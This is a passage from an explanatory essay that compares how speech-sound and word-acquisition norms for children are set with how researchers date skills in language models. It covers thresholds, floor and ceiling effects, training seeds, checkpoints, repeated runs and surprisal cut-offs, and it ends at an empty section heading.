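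If the true age is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band, the rounding error has a standard deviation equal to the band's width divided by √12, or 3.5 months for a one-year band. Rounding could account for about a quarter of the variance between studies in the age for *p*, but less than a twentieth for *s*. McLeod and Crowe recommend six-month bands, which halve the rounding error but also halve the number of children in each band unless the researchers recruit more.

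### Children too old or too young for the test

A study can identify the age at which children learn a sound only if they learn it within the ages tested. When the youngest group already has the sound, the result is a *floor effect*, and when the oldest group still lacks it, the result is a *ceiling effect*. McLeod and Crowe counted both effects, treating each consonant in each study as one data point.

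| Group threshold | Data points | Already acquired in the youngest group | Not yet acquired in the oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–85% | 922 | 395 (42.8%) | 78 (8.4%) |
| 90–100% | 876 | 283 (32.3%) | 130 (14.8%) |

At both levels, about half of the data points give only a limit on the age of acquisition. In the American figures, 14 of the 24 consonants also share an earliest age of exactly 24 months, including *s* and *l*, which most studies date much later. This suggests a floor, which would occur if a study's youngest children were two.

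McLeod and Crowe kept ages limited by the youngest age a study tested (the floor), which makes early sounds look later than they are. They left out results limited by the oldest age tested (the ceiling), which makes late sounds look earlier. Their averages therefore understate the gap between early and late sounds. Suppose four studies date a sound to 48, 54, 60 and 66 months, and a fifth tests children up to 84 months without finding that they have acquired it. Leaving out the fifth study gives an average of 57 months. Entering its oldest age gives 62.4, which is still too low. A median would have been safer, because the median of the five studies is 60 months however late the missing age turns out to be.

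The omissions also differ in how strongly they suggest late acquisition. In one study, thirteen Italian toddlers had not acquired *s*, but the study stopped at 27 months, when few children would be expected to have it. In another study, of 999 Afrikaans-speaking children, *s* and *r* still had not reached the 90% threshold at nine years and five months. The Afrikaans result is strong evidence of late acquisition, at least by the researchers' standard, but neither result affects the averages.

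McLeod and Crowe lowered the averages further by recording the youngest age when a study gave different ages for different word positions, or for boys and girls. If a study gave 36 months for *t* at the start of a word and 60 months at the end, 36 would go into the average. This partly undoes a strict position rule, and it favours early ages most in the studies that reported the most detail. A parent could easily read the average as the age at which children say the sound everywhere in a word, when it may describe only the easiest position.

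### When the order changes

These influences help explain how a higher threshold can go with a lower age, as it did for the palatal consonant of Greek, Turkish and Xhosa. McLeod and Crowe suggest that differences in studies, methods and languages may be responsible, since only 14 of their 64 studies reported both thresholds. The lower-threshold average for that consonant also comes from only four studies. Their standard deviation is 20.6 months, so the average has a standard error of about ten months, before counting any uncertainty in the higher-threshold average.

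The same scatter can change the order of two sounds, so the disagreement over *f* and *s* in Mandarin need not come from the studies' different criteria. In the American figures, every study uses the 90% threshold, and *f* comes 13 months before *s* on average. But if the ages for each sound follow a bell curve, comparing the age for *f* from one study with the age for *s* from another will put *s* first about 23% of the time. Ages from the same study should reverse the order less often, because they come from the same children and transcribers.

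The listener's language may also change the order in which sounds count as acquired. Children acquire *s* before *sh* in English norms, but after a similar *sh* in Japanese norms. Edwards and Beckman describe experiments in which 20 English-speaking and 20 Japanese-speaking adults classified recordings of English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children. The Japanese-speaking adults accepted a narrower range of sounds as *s*, and they rated the English-speaking children's *sh* as more accurate than their *s*. The order may therefore differ between the two languages partly because of what adults accept, and not only because of what children can say.

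The order in which children acquire sounds is steadier for broad classes than for individual sounds. In all four languages that McLeod and Crowe examined separately (English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish), children generally acquired nasals such as *m* and stops such as *p* before most fricatives, the hissing or buzzing sounds such as *s* and *z*. Shriberg and colleagues found no consistent sequence of individual sounds across the norm studies, but they did find ample evidence of a stable sequence at a more general level.

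## What takes the place of the children when the subject is an AI model?

In a norm study, "75%" is a share of children. Tests of AI models also produce percentages, but these can be shares of at least six different things.

| What researchers count | What it corresponds to in a speech study | What "75%" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | One child at several ages | Three quarters of the saved copies have the skill |
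| Training seeds | Different children | Three quarters of the separately trained copies have the skill |
| Sampled runs | One child's repeated attempts at a word | The model succeeds in three of every four attempts at a task |
| Tasks | The words that contain the sound | The model solves three quarters of the tasks |
| Prompts and tools | Ways of eliciting the sound, such as naming a picture or repeating a word | The model shows the skill in three quarters of the set-ups |
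| Models from different developers | Learners with different upbringings | Three quarters of the models on a list have the skill |

Separately trained copies of a model are the closest match to a group of children, because each learns from scratch and none affects the others. But the copies are more alike than children are, since they share a design and usually learn from the same collection of text, while children in a norm study also differ in their families and dialects. Models from different developers vary more widely, but there are few of them, and they are not a random sample from a population.

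The word "seed" can refer to a separately trained copy of a model or to a repeated attempt by the same model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses 20 seeds for each of nine models, but these control the random choices in a finished model's answers, not its training. For each model, this is like testing the same child 20 times. The scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, and they varied most on two tests with only 30 and 40 problems.

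### Why a share of checkpoints is not a prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some property, such as the share of four-year-olds who can say *s*. Checkpoints show one model at successive times, and researchers decide how many to save and examine, so checkpoints are not a population in this sense.

Researchers choose how many checkpoints, or saved versions of a model in training, to keep and test, and their choices differ widely. *Pythia* (2023) introduced language models built for studying how training proceeds. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps and adjusted once per step, after a batch of text. The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Later studies of further copies, saved on the same schedule, used fewer checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci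 and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 per copy to limit the cost. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used 19, with the gaps between them doubling as training went on.

Suppose a model gains a skill at step 28,000 and never loses it.

| Checkpoints examined | Number | Number with the skill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the developers saved | 154 | 116 | 75% |
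| The selection by van der Wal and colleagues | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| The selection by Fehlauer and colleagues | 19 | 3 | 16% |

All three rows describe the same model, which acquires the skill on the same date. Spacing the checkpoints evenly wouldn't solve the problem, because the share of checkpoints with the skill would then depend on how long training continued after the skill appeared. Similarly, a child who learns *s* at exactly five can say it on 12 of the first 16 birthdays (75%), but on only four of the first eight (50%).

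Checkpoints also depend on one another. Two that are close together contain almost the same numbers, so saving ten times as many adds little evidence about what another copy would learn. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how much a skill is delayed when developers withhold the training data for it. They count each training run as one case and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that case. If a run never reaches the target level, or has already reached it at the first test (the floor and ceiling effects of the norm studies), they record only a limit on the date.

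Score changes between neighbouring checkpoints give some information about how much chance affects a result. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models, each with a billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Ten differed in their starting parameter values and ten in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most over the last checkpoints also tended to vary most between models. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the variation between benchmarks in how much the starting values mattered. A developer with a single model can therefore estimate which benchmarks are noisy, but can't tell from the fluctuation whether another training run would have missed a skill altogether.

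### Three ways to reach 75%

Suppose a developer trains four copies of a model and has each copy attempt the same four tasks four times each. Of the 64 attempts, 48 succeed. The table shows three ways this could happen, and what the developer could expect from trying something else if the pattern continued.

| Where the 75% comes from | Retrying a failed task | Training a new copy | Changing the task |
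|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies always succeed and one always fails | Fails again | Gives a working copy about three times in four | Makes no difference |
| Every copy succeeds in three of four runs on each task | Succeeds three times in four | Gives another copy with the same pass rate | Makes no difference |
| Every copy always solves the same three tasks and never the fourth | Fails again | Gives another copy that fails the same task | Succeeds if the new task is like the three solved ones |

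In a speech study, the corresponding results would be that one child in four lacks *s*, every child says it correctly three times in four, or every child misses it in the same one of four words. Average accuracy is 75% in all three cases. Sander's averages could similarly hide whether some children had fully acquired a sound or all of them had partly acquired it.

The share of copies that count as having the skill can depend on how often each copy must succeed. If a copy must succeed more than half the time, 75% of copies have the skill in the case where one copy always fails, and all of them have it in the other two cases. If a copy must succeed in at least 90% of its attempts, the share is still 75% in the first case but falls to zero in the other two. A milestone based on copies could therefore be met or missed because of a criterion that the overall score doesn't show.

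Four copies is also a very small sample. If three of the four have a skill, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share among all the copies the developer could have trained runs from 19% to 99%. Testing the same four copies more times would measure each one's pass rate more precisely but would hardly narrow that interval.

A real model usually shows a mixture of consistent and inconsistent results across tasks of similar length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed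 every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task of that length.

METR says it usually does six independent runs per task. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would agree on only 3% of tasks, and the other 97% would have mixed results. METR found mixed results on about a third of tasks, so the 50% figure comes mostly from differences between tasks. Retrying helps on some tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, but on many others it would waste time.

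However, a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of solving it in six runs out of six. GPT-5 may therefore occasionally fail some of the tasks it seemed always to solve.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard and only the runs differ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its use with two results of 73% accuracy, one with a correlation of 0.66 and one with 0.30. At 0.66, an agent (a model that works in steps and uses tools) mostly succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time. At 0.30, its results are much harder to predict from one run to the next.

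METR's thirds imply a correlation of at least about 0.67, if GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. It answered 44.2% correctly, with a similar correlation of 0.63. The older GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, with a correlation of 0.30, so most of the variation in its results came from differences between runs.

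Both sets of tests used models that OpenAI had already trained. The results show what might happen if someone retried a task or chose another one, but not whether GPT-5 would solve the same tasks if OpenAI trained it again.

### Changing the set-up or the developer

Prompts and tools can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They combined different amounts of information, reasoning settings, instructions to check the answer, time limits and model sizes into 432 set-ups, and ran each five times on every task. The amount of information had the largest effect, ahead of the time limit and model size. Giving an agent more information is like saying a word for a child to repeat in a speech test, though it made a clear difference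 for the agents, while the evidence on imitation in speech tests is mixed.

The share of set-ups in which an agent succeeds depends on which set-ups the researchers include. Wiedmann and colleagues used four levels of information: nothing beyond the task description, the name of a suitable specialist program, instructions for running it, and a full recipe. An agent that failed only when it had nothing beyond the task description would succeed in 75% of the set-ups. If the researchers had tested only the first and last levels, the figure would have been 50%.

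Results vary by chance from run to run, which complicates these comparisons. In 42% of cases, repeating the same set-up on the same task changed whether the agent finished, meaning it submitted an answer in time, right or wrong. On the RNA task, agents finished 61.7% of their runs. About 21% of the set-ups finished every time, 7% never did, and 72% had mixed results. If every set-up had the same 61.7% chance of finishing a run, about 9% would finish every time and 1% never would. The set-ups therefore differ, but a single run is weak evidence about any one of them.

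Even with repeated runs, researchers still need to vary the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this for language models that rate how appropriately people use a second language. Consistent ratings from one model with one prompt support conclusions only about that model and that prompt. A different wording might shift all the ratings or change how the answers rank.

When the subjects are AI models from different developers, the share that has a skill depends on what counts as a separate model. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 publicly available models, eight of which were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. If those eight lacked a skill that all the others had, 75% of the models would have it, even though only one family lacked it. Counting each family once would give a much higher share.

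### How much separately trained copies differ

The *PolyPythias* project provides the broadest evidence on small models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, there were ten copies of each size, or 50 in total. The new copies had different starting weights and received the training text in different batches.

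Accuracy was mostly consistent between copies of the same size. Only two of the 50 stood out, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Their training became unstable, and their final accuracy on some tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If those two lacked a skill that the other eight copies of that size had, 80% of the copies would have the skill, which would pass a 75% threshold but fail a 90% one.

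Copies with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the original copy peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, then settled at about 0.5. Two copies can therefore solve the same share of tasks but differ in which ones they solve, just as two children can pronounce the same percentage of consonants correctly but miss different sounds.

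The early peak doesn't mean the copies had learned the most by then. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities that five copies of each model size assigned to the next word or part of a word. The copies first became more alike, while their predictions mainly reflected how common each word was. They then grew apart between about training steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did. Copies ended up further apart on rare words than on common ones, so skills that depend on rare material may also vary more from copy to copy.

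Larger models can be very consistent on broad tests. Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only the starting values. The standard deviation between copies was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions. It was larger on smaller tests: 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100 questions about cause and effect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tests, but their scores on a grammar test differed by as much as 1.6 points.

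*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all eight received the training data in the same order. But HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable. The choice of test thus seems to explain part of why studies disagree about how much the seed matters.

Averages can also hide differences in particular skills. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three copies on 34 points of grammar under each of 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst copy was only 0.02, but in a tenth of the comparisons it was at least 0.16. The larger gaps tended to occur where accuracy was low. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which models do worse than chance on a choice between two answers. All nine versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model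 went through this dip, but their accuracy at the low point ranged from about 15% to 36%.

The differences can be even greater when a model learns from few examples. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers trained copies of a robot-control model on the same 100 demonstrations. One copy succeeded in six of ten trials and another in none. The unsuccessful copy failed all ten trials again when retested, so its first result probably wasn't just bad luck.

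Even repeating only the last part of training can change a model's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gave an existing model the same further training with different seeds. The resulting models always chose their most probable output, so differences between their scores could not come from randomness in their answers. A test of only 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the paper found that variation from training was roughly twice as large.

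Researchers must also decide whether to count copies whose training went badly. Five of the eight copies in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained successfully. The paper reports the other three but excludes them from its main comparisons because of their poor quality. If only the five successful copies had a skill, the share of copies with it would be 100% excluding the failures and 63% including them. Leaving out failed copies makes a skill look more reliable to train, much as leaving out children who never acquired a sound makes that sound look easier to acquire.

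For many skills, the group threshold may matter less for copies than for children. Marosi and Antal trained two seven-billion-parameter copies and measured how well they named the capitals of countries. The copies reached the chosen level after 1.67 billion and 1.63 billion *tokens* (words and parts of words), a difference of about 2%, whereas children can acquire *s* years apart. With copies this close together, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% would hardly change when the skill counts as acquired. The threshold would matter much more for a skill that some copies learn and others miss, as can happen when results across seeds form two separate groups.

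### When the group has one member

Large developers usually train only one full copy of a model, mainly because of the cost. The developers of Pythia trained one copy of each of their models because they estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. Heineman and colleagues consider training several large models too expensive for most development work. Cost also limited the main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* to a single run per configuration, even though its models are smaller.

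When a model has only one copy, the share of copies that have a skill can only be 0% or 100%, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% of copies would all give the same date. Any other percentage in a milestone for that model must be a share of its runs, its tasks or the set-ups in which researchers tested it.

Testing only one trained copy of a model matters little to someone deciding whether to use a released model, because that person will use the same copy the researchers tested. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how much training a design needs before it acquires a skill. The answer has to cover copies that nobody has trained, and one training run gives no estimate of how much those copies would differ.

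## What happens when skills are dated by training checkpoints?

Checkpoints from even a single training run can show when the model gained a skill, much as repeated tests can show when one child learned to say *s*. Researchers have dated models' skills this way since 2021, using a method taken directly from studies of children's vocabulary.

### Borrowing a vocabulary checklist

In the vocabulary studies, parents use a checklist, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, to mark the words their child says. Researchers fit a logistic curve to the share of children who say a word at each age, and the word's age of acquisition is the age at which the curve reaches 50%. Chang and Bergen (2021) adapted this method to language models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*.

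Chang and Bergen trained four language models for a million steps each on books and Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 and BERT are transformers, the design behind current language models, and the other two are LSTMs, an older design. GPT-2 and one LSTM predict a word only from the words before it, while BERT and the other LSTM also use the words after it. Of the 651 words on the checklist, Chang and Bergen kept the 611 that the models process as a single unit.

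For each word, they collected up to 512 passages that the models had not trained on, hid the word and recorded the probability the model gave it. They converted this probability p to *surprisal*, −log₂(p), which measures in bits how unexpected the word is to the model. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. They averaged surprisal over the passages at each of 208 checkpoints to get a learning curve for each word, which usually started high and fell.

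Chang and Bergen smoothed each curve by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the logistic. The age of acquisition is the training step at which the fitted curve reaches

cut-off = (surprisal at chance + lowest surprisal the model reached for that word) / 2

For the word *for* in one LSTM, chance is 14.9 bits and the lowest surprisal is 4.4, so the cut-off, halfway between them, is 9.65 bits. This is lenient in terms of probability, because 9.65 bits is about one in 800, while the model's best is about one in 21. English text uses *for* much more often than once in 800 words, so a model that predicted each word from its overall frequency alone would already pass. All four models went through a stage like this early in training. For common words, the date may show when the model learned how common the word is, rather than when it learned where the word belongs.

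The table compares what predicts early learning in children and in the models, after allowing for the other properties listed.

| Property of the word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier in all four |
| Appears in longer sentences | Later | Later in three, no clear effect in one LSTM |
| Has more letters | Later | Earlier in all four |
| More concrete | Earlier | No clear effect |
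| Part of speech | Nouns early, function words such as *if* late | Nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives in two models, no clear effect in the other two |

Word frequency alone accounts for 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' dates but only 1% of the variation in children's. The models' first words include *and*, *the* and *a*, and their last include *giraffe* and *popsicle*. Children start with words such as *baby*, *ball* and *dog*. Chang and Bergen take the differences as evidence that children rely on their senses and other people, not only on patterns in language. But the tests also differ. Parents report what a child says aloud, while the models fill gaps in written text.

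Chang and Bergen tried other cut-offs in steps of 10 percentage points, and almost all of these effects kept their direction. Conclusions about which kinds of words come early can therefore hold even if the dates depend on the cut-off.

The dates can be badly wrong. Chang and Bergen considered dating a word's acquisition by the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid, which would avoid calculating chance. But only the lower part of the sigmoid that best fits the curve for the word *for* describes the model's behavior. That sigmoid starts at over 156,000 bits, and its midpoint falls about one four-billionth of a step into training.

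### When the curve pauses

A single sigmoid can describe only one smooth fall in surprisal. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) found that surprisal often levels off near the value that word frequency alone would give, then falls again. They therefore fitted a double sigmoid, which has two falls with a plateau between them.

A plateau can make the date very sensitive to the cut-off. If a word's surprisal starts at 15 bits, levels off for a time at 10 and ends at 4, a cut-off 40% of the way down is 10.6 bits, which the model reaches before the plateau. A cut-off at 50% is 9.5 bits, which the model reaches only after the plateau, so the two dates differ by at least the plateau's length.

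Ma and colleagues tested whether a model learns words faster if it practises with a teacher. At every fourth step, a new model and a fully trained one each completed the same sentence opening, and the new model learned from both versions. The reward for each version depended on a kind of norm, a separate model's estimate of the training step at which an ordinary model would write such text. Text ahead of that schedule earned a higher reward.

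With a 50% cut-off, practice looks very effective. On one set of common words, the model with a teacher reached the cut-off after about 126 steps, compared with 871 for ordinary training, so it was about seven times as fast. Averaged over cut-offs from 50% to 95%, it was only 1.7 times as fast, and at 95% it had no advantage. A reader who saw only the 50% result could easily and greatly overestimate how much training the practice saves.

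The cut-off can also change which method appears faster. Ma and colleagues compared the full method with a version that used only the teacher's examples, looking at how quickly models trained on books learned the words on the children's checklist. At a 50% cut-off, the full method was faster, taking about 290 steps while the examples-only version took 460. Averaged over the range of cut-offs, the examples-only version was faster, taking about 930 steps while the full method took 1,290.

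### Nine dates for one word

A word's surprisal in sentences that contain it shows only whether the model expects the word where it belongs. A model that expected *the* everywhere would score well on *the*. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore compared nine measures, some of which use places where a different word comes next.

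Some of the nine rise and fall during training, so a halfway cut-off doesn't suit them. Ficarra and colleagues instead dated each word to the point where the measure settles, after which no two values differ by 0.07 or more. The table gives their dates for *the* and *climb* in a GPT-2 model trained on about 600 million words. The dates are on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher numbers later.

| Measure | Places tested | *the* | *climb* |
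|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in real text | Where the word comes next | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Surprisal in real text | Where another word comes next | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Surprisal in real text | Both | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Surprisal, weighted by the model's own probabilities | Where the word comes next | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Surprisal, weighted by the model's own probabilities | Where another word comes next | 0.89 | Never settles |
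| Surprisal, weighted by the model's own probabilities | Both | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Difference from a larger model's predictions | Where the word comes next | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Difference from a larger model's predictions | Where another word comes next | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Difference from a larger model's predictions | Both | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The date for *the* ranges from 0.45 to 0.94 depending on the measure, although the model, the training and the settling rule are the same. *Climb* comes later than *the* on most measures but earlier on two, both of which test places where another word comes next. The model seems to take much longer to learn where *the* doesn't belong than where it does.

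None of the nine measures gives an order of word learning much like children's. Across three sets of training text, the correlations between when models learn words and when children do stay between -0.31 and 0.31. Chang and Bergen's finding that models and children learn words in different orders therefore doesn't depend on their choice of measure.

### How much the cut-off moves the date for children and for models

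How far the cut-off moves a date depends on the slope. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that slope for both children and language models. The children's data are repeated checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese.

Frank's model treats learning a word as filling a bucket, with each hearing of the word adding a drop. The log-odds that a child says the word rise in a straight line with the logarithm of age:

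log-odds = κ × ln(age) + a constant for the child and the word

The slope κ is 1 if every drop is the same size, and higher if the same experience adds more to an older child's learning. In the five datasets, the average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 11.5, near the middle of that range, a 10% increase in age triples the odds that a child says a word. With κ fixed at 1, Frank's model put the words' ages of acquisition between 5 and 254 months (21 years), although the checklists cover only the first three years. The logarithm of age also fitted better than age itself in all five datasets, which supports using the logarithmic version of the threshold rule for vocabulary.

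Frank trained copies of GPT-2 on 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Following Chang and Bergen, Frank fitted a sigmoid to each word's surprisal and converted the curve's steepness to the same scale as κ. The median slope was 1.16, and half of the words had slopes between 0.93 and 1.46.

These copies went through the same text many times, which children don't do, so Frank also trained 180 models on different amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words. Their slopes showed no acceleration either. Chang and Bergen's four models, which trained on books and Wikipedia, had similar slopes. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results don't rule out steeper slopes in larger ones.

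Slopes also varied far less among models than among children. The standard deviation of κ across children was 3.2 to 6.6, depending on the dataset. Frank trained another 576 models on different samples of text from two other collections, and their slopes still varied much less than the children's.

On a log scale, moving a threshold from 50% to 90% multiplies the date by 9^(1/slope). The table applies this rule to Frank's slopes.

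| What the percentage measures | Slope | Date at 90% divided by date at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| An average child's chance of saying a word | 10.6 to 13.3 | About 1.2 |
| The share of children who say a word | 6.3 to 10.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| The share of a model's fall in surprisal | 0.93 to 1.46 | 4.5 to 10.6 |

An average child with a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months has a 90% chance at about 24 months. A model with a slope of 1 that reaches its 50% cut-off at step 1,000 reaches 90% at step 9,000. With the median slope of 1.16, it reaches 90% at about step 6,600.

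The share of children corresponds to a speech norm. Its curve has a lower slope than the average child's because some children start talking much earlier than others. In the three datasets where Frank could fit nearly every word, the multiplier is 1.3 to 1.4.

The model's percentage is the share of the total fall in surprisal, for one word in one model, that has already happened, not a share of learners. Raising it from 50% to 90% therefore makes the individual criterion stricter without changing the group threshold. In the intelligibility study by Hustad and colleagues, a similar change for single words multiplied the median age by 2.7, which is still well below 9 but is a fairer comparison than 1.2.

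If the percentage were instead a share of separately trained copies, the date might hardly change, as with Marosi and Antal's two copies. A model's milestone can therefore depend heavily on how well each copy must perform but very little on how many copies must reach that level.

The multiplier of 9 also depends on what counts as 100%. In Frank's sigmoids, 100% is the level at which each word's curve flattens out. Frank also fitted a formula to the average surprisal of models trained on different amounts of text. In this formula, each doubling of the text removes about 20% of the surprisal that more text could still remove. Going from 50% to 90% of the possible improvement would then take about 150 times as much text, because 100% is a limit that no amount of text reaches.

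### Measuring a model against its own best

Chang and Bergen's cut-off depends on how well the model eventually does on each word, so a word the model never learns can still get an early date. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found many such cases when they followed a million examples, each a word in a particular sentence, through five training runs. They looked at 122 examples with some of the earliest dates, in which the word was very unlikely given the few words before it. In 96% of these, surprisal never fell more than 5% (less than 0.8 bits) below chance, so a fall of less than 0.4 bits was enough to count as acquisition.

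Norm studies of speech avoid this problem because every child must meet the same adult standard. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of standard on publicly available models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used 91 simple tasks, such as turning *run* into *running* or naming a country's capital, and about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion tokens of training. They dated each task to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed the threshold.

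With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, different models acquired the tasks in much the same order. The average rank correlation over 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Agreement was substantially lower when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach that share early without being able to do the task.

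They also kept the tasks that a model never learned, placing them together at the end of the order. This avoids the bias in McLeod and Crowe's averages, which left such cases out. It works because comparing orders requires knowing only that a task came last, not when the model would have learned it.

Liu and colleagues propose using the order in which skills appear to monitor whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule, much as clinicians use speech norms. Some tasks combined two others, such as turning *run* into *RUNNING*. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, but in the other 22 it passed the threshold before at least one of them. Some of these reversals may be real, but a brief lucky score could also produce one, because only the first crossing counts.

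### Skills that models lose

A model can lose progress during training. Chang, Tu and Bergen measured forgetting by adding up every rise in an example's surprisal during training. They examined 269 examples that had large rises but ended with low surprisal. In 92% of these, surprisal jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later fell back. A jump of that size cuts the probability of the correct word to less than a fifth of what it was.

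Many of these reversals were systematic. The five runs had different seeds and training text in different orders, yet surprisal for a given example tended to rise and fall at similar points in each. Averaging over more runs would therefore not remove the reversals. Surprisal for one example can also rise while the model's predictions improve overall, if the model has learned that another word is usually more likely in that position.

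*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found a similar reversal inside OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters. The paper examines how the model uses the order in which a text mentions people to find a fact about one of them. It splits this process into three stages, each with its own threshold, and looks for them at ten checkpoints. All three are present after 839 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens, but one is missing at 3.9 trillion. All three are back in the released model, which had further training. The result concerns processing inside the model, not success at a task, but it shows how far apart two reasonable dates can be. The stages are first present together at 839 billion tokens, but they are present for good only at some point after 3.9 trillion.

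Developers usually train a finished language model further, for example to follow instructions or to reason, and this can also remove skills. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures such losses on 12 benchmarks by comparing models with the checkpoints they started from. It adjusts the results for chance because guessing can look like forgetting. A model that guesses at random both before and after the extra training will get about 19% of four-option questions right the first time and wrong the second.

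Further training doesn't have to cause much forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in text like the original training data greatly reduces forgetting, even when the model generates that text itself. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so the size of the benefit in large models is less certain.

A model that fails a test may still have the knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts and then asked it about the earlier ones. For 54 facts the model could no longer recall, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The paper suggests the newer facts may block access to the older ones without erasing them. If so, a skill might seem to disappear and return even though the model had it throughout, much as a child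 who has lost a front tooth may mispronounce *s* for a while.

### First crossing or lasting success

When scores can fall as well as rise, the date a skill counts as acquired depends on how long the model must keep it. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 80%.

| Training step | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
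| Score | 55% | 82% | 71% | 78% | 84% | 86% | 79% | 85% |

The score first crosses the threshold at step 20,000. If it must stay above the threshold from then on, the date is step 80,000, because of the dip to 79%. Requiring two passing checkpoints in a row gives step 50,000. A settling rule like that of Ficarra and colleagues, with a tolerance of 10 points, gives step 40,000, when the score is still below the threshold, because the rule tests only whether the score has stopped changing much.

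Dating a skill by the first checkpoint that passes the threshold tends to date it too early, because a checkpoint can pass by chance. Suppose a model's true score stays five points below the threshold and its measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of five points. Each checkpoint then has a 16% chance of passing. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 82%. Saving more checkpoints therefore makes a falsely early date more likely, even though it should make the dating more precise.

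Requiring the score to stay above the threshold has the opposite bias. Once the true score is five points above the threshold, each checkpoint still has a 16% chance of failing by bad luck, and a single failure delays the date. Requiring two passes in a row is a reasonable compromise. It cuts the chance of a false early date over ten checkpoints from 82% to below 20%, and a later dip doesn't change the date. But the second pass adds less protection if errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to go in the same direction.

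Further training can change the date of lasting success, though not the date of a first crossing. In the example, step 80,000 qualifies only because the record ends there, and a score of 79% at step 90,000 would disqualify it. Researchers who report a date for lasting success therefore need to say when testing stopped and whether the tests covered any later training to follow instructions or to reason.

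## How should repeated runs of one model be counted?

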